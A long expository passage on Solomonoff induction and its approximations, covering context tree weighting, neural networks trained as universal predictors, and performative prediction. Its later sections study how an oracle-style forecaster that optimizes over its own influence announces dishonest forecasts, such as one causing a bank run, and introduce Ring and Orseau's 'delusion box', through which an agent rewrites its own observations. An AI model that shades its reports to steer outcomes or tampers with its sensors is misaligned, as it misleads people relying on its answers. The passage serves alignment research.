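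Filan and colleagues prove that neither prior has a good approximation that always runs in polynomial time, though a cleverer method could still be faster. If S_Kt had such an approximation, a program could print the diagonal sequence against it in polynomial time too, and the agent would be wrong on every turn. This contradicts the agent's loss bound, which allows only a logarithmic number of errors. The argument for S_Fast is similar. A predictor that learns every sequence computable in polynomial time therefore cannot run in polynomial time, just as a predictor that learns every computable sequence cannot be computable.

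Vladimir Vovk avoided this problem in 1989 by fixing the limits in advance. His predictor runs in polynomial time and predicts well in every environment within a chosen running time and program size. Filan and colleagues object that the choice is arbitrary and that slightly slower environments may fall outside the limits. The direct method has the same trade-off, and some such choice seems unavoidable for an agent that has to answer on time.

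### Context tree weighting

The agent can also replace the class of all programs with a smaller class whose weighted sum it can calculate exactly. Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, uses hypotheses in which the probability of the next bit depends only on the last few bits, called the context.

For each context, the method counts the bits that have followed it. If a 0s and b 1s have followed a context so far, the estimated probability that the next bit is a 0 is

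(a + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

Suppose the agent has seen 0101. A hypothesis with no context counts all four bits together, so a and b are both 2, and the probability that the next bit is 0 is 2.5/5, or 0.5. A hypothesis with one symbol of context counts only the bits that followed a 1, because the last bit was a 1. The only such bit so far is a 0, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

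The agent can average the two hypotheses as a Bayesian mixture instead of choosing between them. The mixture starts with equal weights, and the table shows the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the next bit. The one-symbol hypothesis gives the first bit a probability of 0.5 because it has no context yet.

| Seen so far | Next bit | No context | One symbol of context | Weight on one symbol | Mixture |
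|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 010 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| 0101 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.700 |

The number of hypotheses grows very quickly as the maximum context length increases, because the number of earlier bits that matter can depend on the values of those bits. For example, the next bit might depend on one earlier bit if that bit was a 1, but on three earlier bits if it was a 0. Each such arrangement forms a tree, and there are about 10¹⁸¹ trees with contexts of up to 10 bits, far too many to list.

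Context tree weighting adds them all up with a simple rule. For each context s, let E(s) be the probability that the estimator gave to all the bits that followed s. The method then calculates

W(s) = ½ · E(s) + ½ · W(0s) · W(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the two contexts that look one bit further back. The first term covers the trees that stop at s, and the second covers those that continue. At the maximum length, W(s) is just E(s). Expanding the formula for the empty context gives the weighted sum over all the trees. A new bit changes the counts in only one context of each length, so with contexts of up to 10 bits the agent updates 11 values per observation.

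The usual regret bound also applies here. Suppose that in the true environment each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it, and that the method considers no longer contexts. The weight of 1/2 on the correct tree adds 1 bit of regret, and each of the two unknown probabilities adds about half the logarithm of the number of times its context occurs, plus 1 bit. After a million observations, the total regret is at most about 23 bits relative to a predictor given both probabilities from the start.

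The method cannot learn patterns that a short context does not capture. It would treat the binary digits of π much like coin tosses. It also could not learn Putnam's law about prime-numbered positions, since the last few observations do not reveal whether the next position is prime. Carnap proposed much the same restriction for inductive logic. The restriction makes it possible to run the method on ordinary computers, and in 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues used it in an approximation of AIXI.

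### Learning the machine from a dataset

All these methods fix a machine or a class of hypotheses before the data arrive. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proposes an agent that also learns which machine to use. His method is uncomputable, so it is a different ideal to approximate.

Young starts from the fact that many learning problems supply separate sequences instead of one long one. An agent could join them end to end, but it might then treat their order as evidence. For example, if someone had sorted the sequences, the agent could learn the sorting rule instead of what the sequences have in common. Young draws on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that if reordering an infinite series does not change its probability, the series behaves as though someone had first picked a probability distribution at random and then drawn each item from it independently.

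A hierarchical agent therefore gives a weight to each universal machine U, and each machine has its own universal prior M_U. After the sequences x₁, x₂ and so on, the weight of U is proportional to

(starting weight of U) · M_U(x₁) · M_U(x₂) · …,

which is the same in any order. The agent predicts the next sequence with the average of the machines' priors under the new weights.

After ten 0s, the ordinary machine described earlier gives odds of 32,768 to 1 that the next bit is a 0, and the flipping machine gives the same odds for a 1. An agent that weights the two machines equally therefore gives 0 and 1 equal probability on the first sequence. If the eleventh bit is a 0, the odds for the ordinary machine rise to 32,768 to 1. If the agent keeps these odds and another sequence begins with ten 0s, it gives an eleventh 0 a probability of about 0.9999. An agent that started afresh with the flipping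 machine each time would wrongly predict a 1 on every such sequence.

The first of Young's two main results is that, on a single sequence, hierarchical priors are exactly the same class as ordinary universal priors. In one direction, an average of universal mixtures is a universal mixture, because one can multiply out the weights. Conversely, any hierarchical prior is one of the hypotheses in any universal prior's mixture, so Young can split off a little of its weight. The rest of the mixture is still a universal prior once its weights are rescaled, and the two parts together give a hierarchical form of the original.

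The second result bounds the agent's regret over a whole dataset. If the process that generated the data has weight w among the machines, the agent's total loss exceeds that of the true process by less than −log w. With a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ and 1,000 sequences, the extra loss averages less than 0.05 bits per sequence.

Young claims that the method is the ideal solution to learning from sets of sequences and offers it as an upper bound for language models, which train on many separate documents. The claim depends partly on his stated assumption that a computable version of de Finetti's theorem extends to the semimeasures he uses. He also accepts that his agent depends on its starting weights, just as Solomonoff's depends on the choice of machine. Data from many sequences can correct poor starting weights, but the first few predictions still reflect them.

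### The gold standard and Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard", which suggests that an agent benefits from getting closer to it. The ideal is attractive mainly because all universal priors converge to the truth in every computable environment. But two computable approximations need not converge, so defenders cannot rely on both convergence and approximation. Sterkenburg attributes this dilemma to the philosopher Sven Neth, who published it in 2023.

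Universal priors converge because each dominates the others. Computable predictors need not dominate each other, because each has its own diagonal sequence, which another predictor may learn easily. The two estimators from the last example do not converge on the sequence 0101…, however long it runs. After 1,000 bits, the estimator without context assigns a probability of 0.5 to the next bit being 0, while the one with a single symbol of context assigns about 0.999.

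Approximations that dominate one another can all miss the same computable pattern. If one of them gives its diagonal sequence a probability that shrinks to zero, the others must also give that sequence a probability that shrinks to zero. A defender who accepts only such approximations would then need an assumption about the world stronger than computability to explain why they agree.

An engineer who uses 3.1416 for π knows how large the rounding error is, but no program can calculate in general how far an estimate of M's prediction is from the true value. The comparison with π therefore gives weak support to another possible reply, that the agent's real beliefs are those of M and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them.

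It is also unclear what counts as an approximation. Sterkenburg argues that any computable predictor qualifies on some machine. For example, a universal machine can be designed to give the estimator that ignores context the one-bit code word 0, and to start the code word of every other hypothesis with sixty 1s. With a length limit of 59 bits, only the estimator remains. It then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, although it will never learn the sequence 0101…. Raising the limit far enough would bring in better hypotheses, but the advice to approximate the ideal does not show that this starting point is bad.

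The best reply to the objection that these approximations lose universal convergence comes from ideal epistemology, for which Sterkenburg cites the philosopher J. R. Carr. If a standard can guide people who will never meet it, the ideal is still useful despite this loss, as long as it helps rank the methods people can use.

For a fixed machine, Solomonoff induction does give a way to rank approximations by their limits on program length and running time. Raising either limit can only add programs to the sum, so the probability of the observed sequence never falls and the total log loss never rises. Filan and colleagues also use Solomonoff's predictor as a benchmark, showing that the bounds for S_Kt are worse only by a logarithmic factor. Both uses count against the view that the ideal offers no guidance.

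However, this ranking does not help with most practical choices. Sterkenburg thinks the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and he would rather have designers study the assumptions behind their methods. Even on a fixed machine, an agent limited to about 10¹⁸ steps could run 40-bit programs for a million steps each or 30-bit programs for a billion. Either choice includes programs that the other leaves out, so neither is always better. S_Kt settles such choices by counting each doubling of the running time as one extra bit of length, but Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to prefer that rate to any other.

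## Neural networks trained to approximate universal prediction

The approximations described so far sum over hypotheses each time they make a prediction. A neural network can learn to make similar predictions without listing any hypotheses. It is a formula, with many adjustable numbers called parameters, that turns the observations so far into probabilities for the next one. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's average log loss over many sequences. If each sequence comes from an environment drawn at random from some prior, the network with the lowest possible loss predicts exactly as the Bayesian mixture under that prior does.

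### Training as mixture learning

Suppose that, for each training sequence, someone picks an environment ν with probability w_ν and lets it produce n observations. Nobody tells the network which environment it was. The probability that training produces the sequence x is then ξ(x), where ξ is the Bayesian mixture of the environments with these weights. The average loss of a predictor ρ on these sequences splits into two parts:

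average loss = Σ ξ(x) · (−log ρ(x))

= Σ ξ(x) · (−log ξ(x)) + Σ ξ(x) · log(ξ(x)/ρ(x))

= H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ).

The average loss of a predictor ρ is the entropy of the training data, which is the same for every predictor, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ξ and ρ. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when ρ gives every sequence the same probability as ξ. Minimizing the average loss therefore brings ρ closer to the mixture ξ.

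In the earlier example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads with probability 0.9. On the first toss, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.7, and the entropy is 0.881 bits. A network that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, so its gap is 0.119 bits. After two heads, the best prediction is 0.806. The network's parameters are fixed after training, so it has to compute 0.806 from the two observations alone, using a procedure that gives the same result as Bayes' rule. Researchers call this amortised inference because most of the computation happens in advance, during training.

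The argument assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the mixture and that training finds it. Researchers can check this where an exact algorithm for the mixture exists. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review several such tests, many of them their own. Networks trained on coins of unknown bias matched the exact Bayesian predictions, and their internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails. In a harder test, where the bias changed at unknown times, the networks' total loss over 256 observations was within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact algorithm's. Because the training data supplied the prior, a network trained on one distribution of switching times did worse on another, as does the exact algorithm for the first distribution.

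### Sequences from a universal machine

If training data determine a network's prior, data from a universal machine should teach the network something close to Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tested this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) by feeding random bits to a universal monotone machine and using its outputs as training sequences. If the machine runs without limits, the probability that its output begins with x is exactly M(x), so sampling from Solomonoff's prior is much easier than calculating it.

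Some programs never stop, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limit the program length, the number of steps and the length of the output. They prove that the resulting prior approaches M as the limits increase. Most networks train on sequences of a fixed length, so they pad shorter outputs with arbitrary symbols and leave the padding out of the loss. The network therefore learns the normalised version of the prior.

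Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore drew programs from a distribution in which each symbol depends on the two before it, as Genewein and colleagues explain. This increased the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. The change preserves universality for much the same reason that a biased coin can replace a fair one.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network, including LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, and Transformers, which look back over all the symbols in a fixed window. They used three kinds of data:

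| Training data | Purpose | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of a universal machine | Approximating Solomonoff induction | Large Transformers transferred what they had learned to other tasks |
| Sources in which the next bit depends on a variable number of earlier bits | Comparison with context tree weighting, which is exactly optimal here | The largest LSTMs and Transformers matched the optimum |
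| Algorithmic tasks that need different kinds of memory | Comparison across levels of difficulty | Larger networks generally did better |

The test in the second row is the strongest because the right answer is known. Genewein and colleagues report that it used 6,000 sequences of 256 bits, from sources with contexts of up to 24 bits. The large Transformer followed the exact predictions closely even on individual sequences. The evidence from universal-machine data is less direct. The networks transferred some skill to tasks such as reversing a string and arithmetic with remainders, which suggests that they had learned reusable patterns. But transfer could also come from a much narrower mixture that includes those patterns.

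The networks also stopped matching context tree weighting on longer sequences. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the same networks on 1,024 bits, the LSTMs became somewhat worse and the Transformers failed badly, probably because their training had never included positions beyond 256. Context tree weighting works equally well at any length. The mixture argument applies only to sequences like those in training, so it gives no reason to expect a network to match the exact algorithm on others.

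*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) also trains models on randomly generated data before giving them real data, and derives complementary theoretical results.

### What a small training gap allows

A trained network ρ never matches the mixture ξ exactly. The gap between them, η = D(ξ‖ρ), is the network's average loss in excess of the minimum. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest in a footnote that if an approximation is accurate to within εₜ at step t, these errors add to Solomonoff's bound on the total error. But training controls only the average excess loss over sequences drawn from the prior, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular sequence.

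Li and Teng show how much this matters. If the gap is at most η, then in any environment of prior weight w,

total expected squared error ≤ 1.10 · (log(1/w) + η/w),

where the sum counts the errors on both symbols. The first term is the familiar cost of learning which environment is the true one. The second is the cost of imperfect training, and it grows very quickly as the environment becomes rarer. For η = 0.001, the two terms are:

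| Prior weight of the environment | log(1/w) | η/w |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁵ | 5 | 0.03 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 10 | 1.02 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | 1,049 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 30 | 1,073,742 |

For an environment with weight 2⁻²⁰, the exact mixture's total error is at most about 14, but the bound for the trained network is about 1,172. Sequences from this environment make up about a millionth of the training data, so an extra loss of 1,049 bits on them raises the average loss by 0.001 bits. For an environment with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the gap would have to be below 10⁻²⁸ bits for the second term not to exceed the first.

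Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable by constructing a bad predictor with a small gap. They use an environment that always produces the same sequence z, and a beginning y of z to which the mixture gives a small probability q. The bad predictor copies the mixture everywhere except on the N bits of z after y, where it gives each bit probability 1/2.

Each altered prediction comes up in training with probability at most q, and answering 1/2 instead of the mixture's probability increases the loss by at most 1 bit on average. The gap is therefore at most qN, so N can be as large as η/q. But in the environment, y always occurs, and each altered prediction adds 1/2 to the squared error. If q is 2⁻²⁰ and η is 0.001, the predictor can answer 1/2 on 1,048 bits in a row, which adds 524 to its total error.

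This construction reaches η/w only if the beginning y is about as improbable as the environment itself. Li and Teng find infinitely many such cases under the universal prior. Their sequences start with m 1s, a 0 and m patternless bits, then continue with 0s forever. A program for the whole sequence needs little besides the patternless bits, so y already accounts for nearly all of the environment's complexity. After y, the exact mixture has little left to learn and soon predicts only 0s. The bad predictor can keep predicting the 0s as if they were coin tosses for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the environment's complexity.

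This result concerns the worst predictor that a given gap allows. Ordinary training may produce better ones, but a low average loss doesn't rule out bad ones, even when the match is as close as it was on coins with a changing bias. With a gap of 0.014 bits, a network could still predict 1/2 for more than 200 steps along one particular sequence, provided that the sequence's beginning has a probability below about 1 in 18,000.

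The picture is much better on average. If one draws environments from the training prior, Li and Teng prove that the expected extra squared error is at most η ln 2, or about 0.0007 in the example. Their proof uses an exact identity:

average error of ρ = average error of ξ + error of ρ measured against ξ.

After two heads in the coin example, the mixture's probability of heads is 0.806. The true probability is either 0.5 or 0.9, so the mixture's average squared error is 0.0288. A network that answers 0.756 differs from the mixture by 0.05, so its average squared error is 0.0288 + 0.05², or 0.0313. The network is closer to the truth than the mixture if the coin is fair and further from it if the coin is biased, but its average squared error over the two cases depends only on how far its answer is from the mixture's.

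The distinction also affects how to interpret Genewein and colleagues' formula for a network's loss in a true environment μ, which adds the entropy of μ, the divergence between μ and M, and an approximation gap D(M‖ρ). The gap is an average over the sequences that M produces, but the loss in μ depends on the sequences that μ produces. The two averages can differ by a factor of about 1/w, so a network with a small approximation gap can still predict poorly in a rare environment.

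### Changing the training data

Users rarely meet environments in the same proportions as in training. Li and Teng show that if no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average excess error is of order log C + Cη. If a family of tasks has 0.1% of the training weight and a user cares only about that family, C is 1,000. With η = 0.001, the two terms are about 10 and 1. If the designer raises the family's share to 10% and η stays the same, the terms fall to about 3.3 and 0.01.

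Li and Teng use this to explain why adding examples of rare but important tasks, including artificial ones, can help. They also cite earlier work that found that when small networks are trained to imitate larger ones, good average performance can hide losses on rare classes.

The same result covers a change of universal machine. If two machines' complexities never differ by more than c bits, their priors' weights differ by a factor of at most 4^c. The bound therefore has the same form for either machine, but it can be very large. At c = 10 and η = 0.001, the second term is again about 1,049. For a difference of 300 bits, 4^c exceeds 10¹⁸⁰. Changing the machine raises the bound for exact Solomonoff induction by at most the length of a translator, but it can raise the bound for a trained network by an amount exponential in that length.

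Instead of the average loss, designers could minimize the worst excess loss in any category, if they know which category each training sequence belongs to. The network doesn't need these labels after training. Without labels, they can minimize the average of the squared total loss, which gives more weight to sequences the network predicts very badly. This replaces the term η/w in the bound with √(η/w), but η then measures a gap in squared loss, and the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

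Networks also learn from a finite number of sequences, which can make the expected gap infinite. In Li and Teng's example, a fair coin produces the training data, and the learner must choose between a predictor that is certain of 0 and one that gives 1 a probability of 1/4. If 100 training tosses all come up 0, the learner chooses the first predictor and has infinite loss on the first 1 it later sees. The chance of this is below 10⁻³⁰, but even a tiny chance of infinite loss makes the average infinite. Squared error cannot be infinite on a sequence of fixed length, and Li and Teng show that the expected squared error due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. They leave open what happens on sequences longer than those in training, where the Transformers failed.

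Li and Teng say that they used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, and that they then checked and revised them. The rare-prefix argument is short enough for a reader to verify by hand.

### Simplicity in random networks

A network might favour simple patterns even before it sees any data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2025) examines this in networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no. With three inputs, such a function is a table of 8 answers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions.

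Sterkenburg describes a study in which Mingard and colleagues chose a network's parameters at random, recorded which function it computed, and treated each function's frequency as its prior probability. They estimated a function's complexity with Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. The prior probability of a function f roughly followed 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃ is this estimate, so a function that takes 10 more bits to describe would be about a thousand times less likely. The pattern hardly depended on how they drew the parameters, and other complexity measures gave similar results.

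Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks generalise well because this preference for simplicity matches the structure of real data. They note a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction, since both include every hypothesis in principle and give simpler ones exponentially more weight. The comparison is limited because a fixed-size network that computes Boolean functions covers only finitely many of them, whereas M covers all programs.

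### Weighting a language model's hypotheses

A designer can also apply Solomonoff's idea outside the network, by having a language model propose hypotheses and then weighting them. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, using Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, usually five cells by five. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, such as moving the odd columns down and the even columns up. The solver must then produce the output for one more input grid.

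For each puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed six hypotheses in words. Barber and colleagues gave each hypothesis h the score

score(h) = simplicity(h) × accuracy(h).

Accuracy is the share of cells that h predicts correctly on the training pairs. Simplicity falls linearly from 1 for the shortest hypothesis to 0 for the longest, with length measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Barber and colleagues rescaled the scores to add up to 1, then combined the hypotheses' predictions for each cell.

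Barber and colleagues compared the new method with Bayesian averaging that started all six hypotheses with equal weight. Bayesian averaging put most of its weight on the most likely hypothesis, even when that hypothesis was partly wrong. The new method spread its weight more evenly, and they report that its confidence was better calibrated.

However, the more even spread comes from departing from Solomonoff induction. Suppose one hypothesis gets all 75 cells right on three training pairs and another gets 60 right, giving accuracy scores of 1 and 0.8. With ten colours and an assumed error rate of 10%, Bayesian averaging divides the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first by 81 for each of its 15 wrong cells, or by more than 10²⁸. A Solomonoff mixture with the same assumption about errors would do the same, because it also updates by Bayes' rule.

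The simplicity score also penalizes length much less steeply than Solomonoff's prior does. If the six lengths range from 40 to 80 tokens, a hypothesis of 60 tokens has half the simplicity score of the shortest. Under a weight of 2^(−length), even at only one bit per token, it would have about a millionth of the shortest's weight. But the longest hypothesis always scores 0, so the method discards it even if it is the only one that fits every cell. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not universal and cannot recover a rule that GPT-4 fails to propose. Their results may support cautious averaging on these puzzles, but they do little to test the universal prior.

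### Is the learned bias universal?

Sterkenburg finds the result of Mingard and colleagues interesting but objects to treating Lempel–Ziv complexity as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior. Every predictor favours simplicity under some description scheme, so a match with one popular compressor shows only which assumption is built into the network. Researchers still have to find out what kinds of data suit that assumption and where it fails. In his view, calling the assumption universal adds nothing to the explanation, and the optimality results for Solomonoff induction do not apply to it.

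*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a related argument about ordinary compression programs, which detect statistical redundancy such as repeated passages. A string can have a short program without such redundancy. For example, a pseudorandom number generator can turn a short starting number into millions of bits that have low Kolmogorov complexity but no repeated pattern that Lempel–Ziv compression could use. If a network closely matched the compressor on such strings, that would count against the claim that the network approximates M.

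Defenders can point to stronger evidence from large language models, which are Transformers trained on text. Genewein and colleagues report tests of how well Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compresses other kinds of data. It compressed small images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG, and speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model. When it is included, the compressed images take up about 140 times as much space as the originals.

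Scale seems to matter for this kind of transfer. *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that small Transformers could learn to compress several kinds of data but generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not seen. The large models have clearly learned patterns that are useful beyond text, which is some evidence of a broad prior. But this does not show that they weight hypotheses by program length, since many other broad priors would also beat PNG and FLAC.

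Genewein and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that training on large and varied collections of text, code and mathematics amounts to training on an approximately universal distribution. The derivation from log loss shows only that an ideal network learns the mixture behind its data, not that this mixture is approximately universal. Grau-Moya and colleagues built their mixture from a universal machine with stated limits, so they could say what their networks were supposed to approximate. Nobody can do the same for text on the internet, because nobody can list the environments that produced it or their weights.

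There is also evidence that real language models depart from any exact mixture. A Bayesian agent's current prediction must equal the probability-weighted average of its possible next predictions. In the coin example, the agent first gives heads a probability of 0.7, which rises to 0.757 after heads and falls to 0.567 after tails, and 0.7 × 0.757 + 0.3 × 0.567 = 0.7. Genewein and colleagues cite a study by Falck and colleagues that found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models. They reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, and they attribute the violations to the models' remaining distance from that optimum.

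This reply is consistent with the mathematics, but it makes the claim about real networks depend on the size of a gap that nobody can measure directly. A language model's average loss is the entropy of the data plus this gap. A developer can observe the loss but, without knowing the entropy of human text, cannot tell how much of the loss is due to imperfect training.

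## Agents whose only goal is to predict correctly

Log loss measures how well Solomonoff induction predicts, but Solomonoff induction does not act to lower its loss. It computes M(xa)/M(x) for each possible next symbol a and reports the results, with no step that chooses among possible futures. On fair coin tosses, it loses about 1 bit per toss for as long as the tosses continue, even if a much more predictable sequence is available elsewhere. Training a neural network on a fixed dataset is similar. Training searches for parameters with low loss but cannot change the data, so it can lower the loss only by predicting the data better.

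This changes if a predictor can affect what it predicts and chooses its outputs with that effect in mind. A forecaster might influence events just by announcing a probability. An agent with a wider range of actions can arrange the world, or its own sensors, so that its predictions come true.

### Forecasts that change the event

Suppose an event happens with exactly the probability that a forecaster announces. Every announcement is then accurate, but some are cheaper than others. If the forecaster announces p, its expected log loss is

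−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The expected log loss is 1 bit for announcing 0.5, 0.47 bits for 0.9 and 0.08 bits for 0.99. A forecaster that minimizes its expected loss and accounts for its influence on the event will therefore announce a probability as close to 0 or 1 as it can, with no reason to prefer either. The earlier argument that log loss rewards honest reports relied on the report not changing the event's probability.

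Influence over events does not by itself make a forecaster favour extreme forecasts. A forecaster that uses Laplace's rule in the same situation and ignores its own effect also shapes events heavily. Early events push its forecasts up or down, and the forecasts then settle at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions "performative" if they influence the outcome they are about. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They distinguish two standards for such predictions. A performatively optimal prediction has the lowest expected loss, counting its effect on the outcome. A performatively stable prediction has the lowest expected loss on the outcomes it brings about, holding those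 outcomes fixed.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a simplified version, if the forecaster announces p, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2 · (p − 0.5).

| Forecast | Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by almost seven percentage points, but announcing a higher number makes the coin more predictable, which improves the score more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

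A forecaster can reach the stable forecast by retraining. At each step, it measures how often the coin lands heads under the current forecast and announces that frequency as the next one. Starting from 0.5, it announces 0.7, then 0.74, then 0.748, and approaches 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges this way if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the prediction.

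*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the stable forecast can also be the worst one available. Suppose that when a forecaster announces a probability p of heads, the actual probability becomes 0.5 + 0.8 · (p − 0.5). The only accurate announcement is 0.5, but its expected squared error, 0.25, is the highest of any announcement. Announcing 1 makes heads 90% likely and reduces the error to 0.1. Under log loss, the best announcements are about 0.96 and 0.04. Announcing 0.96 makes the actual probability about 0.87 and gives an expected loss of 0.66 bits, compared with 1 bit for announcing 0.5.

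The better standard depends on what the forecast is for. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that people who deploy models usually want the lowest loss, and it discusses stability partly as an easier substitute for optimality. Someone who wants to know the truth should prefer the stable forecast, because the optimal one misstates the odds.

### Can a scoring rule keep forecasts honest?

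In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) consider the problem from the perspective of someone who wants honest answers. They are motivated by "oracle AI", a proposed kind of system that answers questions about the world but does not pursue goals in it. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. An honest forecast is therefore a fixed point of the function that maps each announced forecast to the probabilities the forecaster holds after announcing it.

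One of their examples is a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, which readers use when deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces probability p, the run happens with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares them with the two announcements that locally minimize expected log loss.

| Announced | Actual probability of a run | Expected log loss (bits) |
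|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.435 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.469 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.971 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.469 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.364 |

A forecaster that minimizes its expected loss announces 97.3% and very probably causes a bank run. It could have made an honest forecast of 10%, and the bank would probably have survived. It announces 97.3% only because a run that is 93.7% likely is slightly easier to predict than the absence of a run at any low announcement.

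The inaccuracy in the last row is typical. At a fixed point p, the slope of the expected log loss is

f′(p) · log((1 − p)/p),

where f′(p) measures how strongly the announcement moves the event. A small departure from an honest report costs almost nothing in accuracy, because honesty is the bottom of a smooth curve. But the departure also moves the event closer to certainty or further from it, and this changes the loss in direct proportion. The slope is zero only if the announcement has no influence at that point or p is exactly 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule that makes honesty the unique best policy when forecasts have no influence, fails in some cases of this kind. They also show that if one draws f at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best forecast almost surely isn't honest, unless it lies at the edge of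 the range.

The errors can be substantial. With squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast can be off by at most half the strength of the influence. If announcing a probability of 1 instead of 0 would make the event 20 percentage points more likely, that forecast can be up to 10 points off. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly chosen linear influences. In the 948 runs that finished, the forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual distribution and 0.15 away from the honest forecast. These are toy models, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the errors would be for a real forecaster.

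For events with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the rule penalizes the same mistake very differently at different probabilities. To keep the error below 0.01 when the influence may be as strong as 1, it penalizes a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. Every rule with such a guarantee provably has a similar defect. The rule in this example also favours the highest or the lowest fixed point over the others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

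A more promising remedy is to stop the forecaster from optimizing over its own influence. The training method can hold the outcome probabilities fixed while it adjusts the forecast, then repeat this with the new probabilities. The forecasts it settles on are fixed points, meaning they match the probabilities that result from publishing them. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% falls to 10%, and one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, and the starting point determines which one readers get. This method removes the incentive to cause a run, but a run can still happen.

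Other proposals try to remove the influence itself. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier work in which the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers a decision maker who asks what would happen under each of several actions and then picks one. It proposes making several predictors compete for a fixed total score, so that none of them benefits from steering the decision maker towards an easily predictable action.

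A forecaster can have a good track record and still steer the events it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no efficient test can tell the two apart. In the example where events follow the announcement exactly, a forecaster that always announces 0.99 and one that always announces 0.5 would both have flawless records.

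### Acting to make predictions come true

An agent that can act has many more ways to predict correctly than one that only observes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) define a prediction-seeking agent by modifying AIXI. The agent scores 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one, and it chooses its actions to score as much as possible over the next m turns.

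Let h be the history of actions and observations so far, and let ρ be the agent's prior, for example a universal prior. The agent's prediction is whichever next observation has the highest probability under ρ. To choose an action, it uses two equations:

value of action a after h = Σ ρ(o | h, a) · (value of the history h, a, o)

value of history h = u(h) + (highest value of any action after h),

where the sum runs over possible observations o, and u(h) is 1 if the agent correctly predicted the latest observation. The second equation applies up to the horizon, after which nothing counts. The agent takes the action with the highest value. AIXI uses the same equations with a reward in place of u(h).

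Suppose one action shows the agent a fair coin toss and another shows it a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The agent expects 0.5 correct predictions per turn from the fair coin and 0.9 from the biased one, so it watches the biased coin.

Ring and Orseau then add a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that can rewrite what the agent observes. Each action has two parts. One part goes to the outside world, and the other is a program for the box. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything. The box stands for the control any real agent has over its immediate surroundings, including its own sensors.

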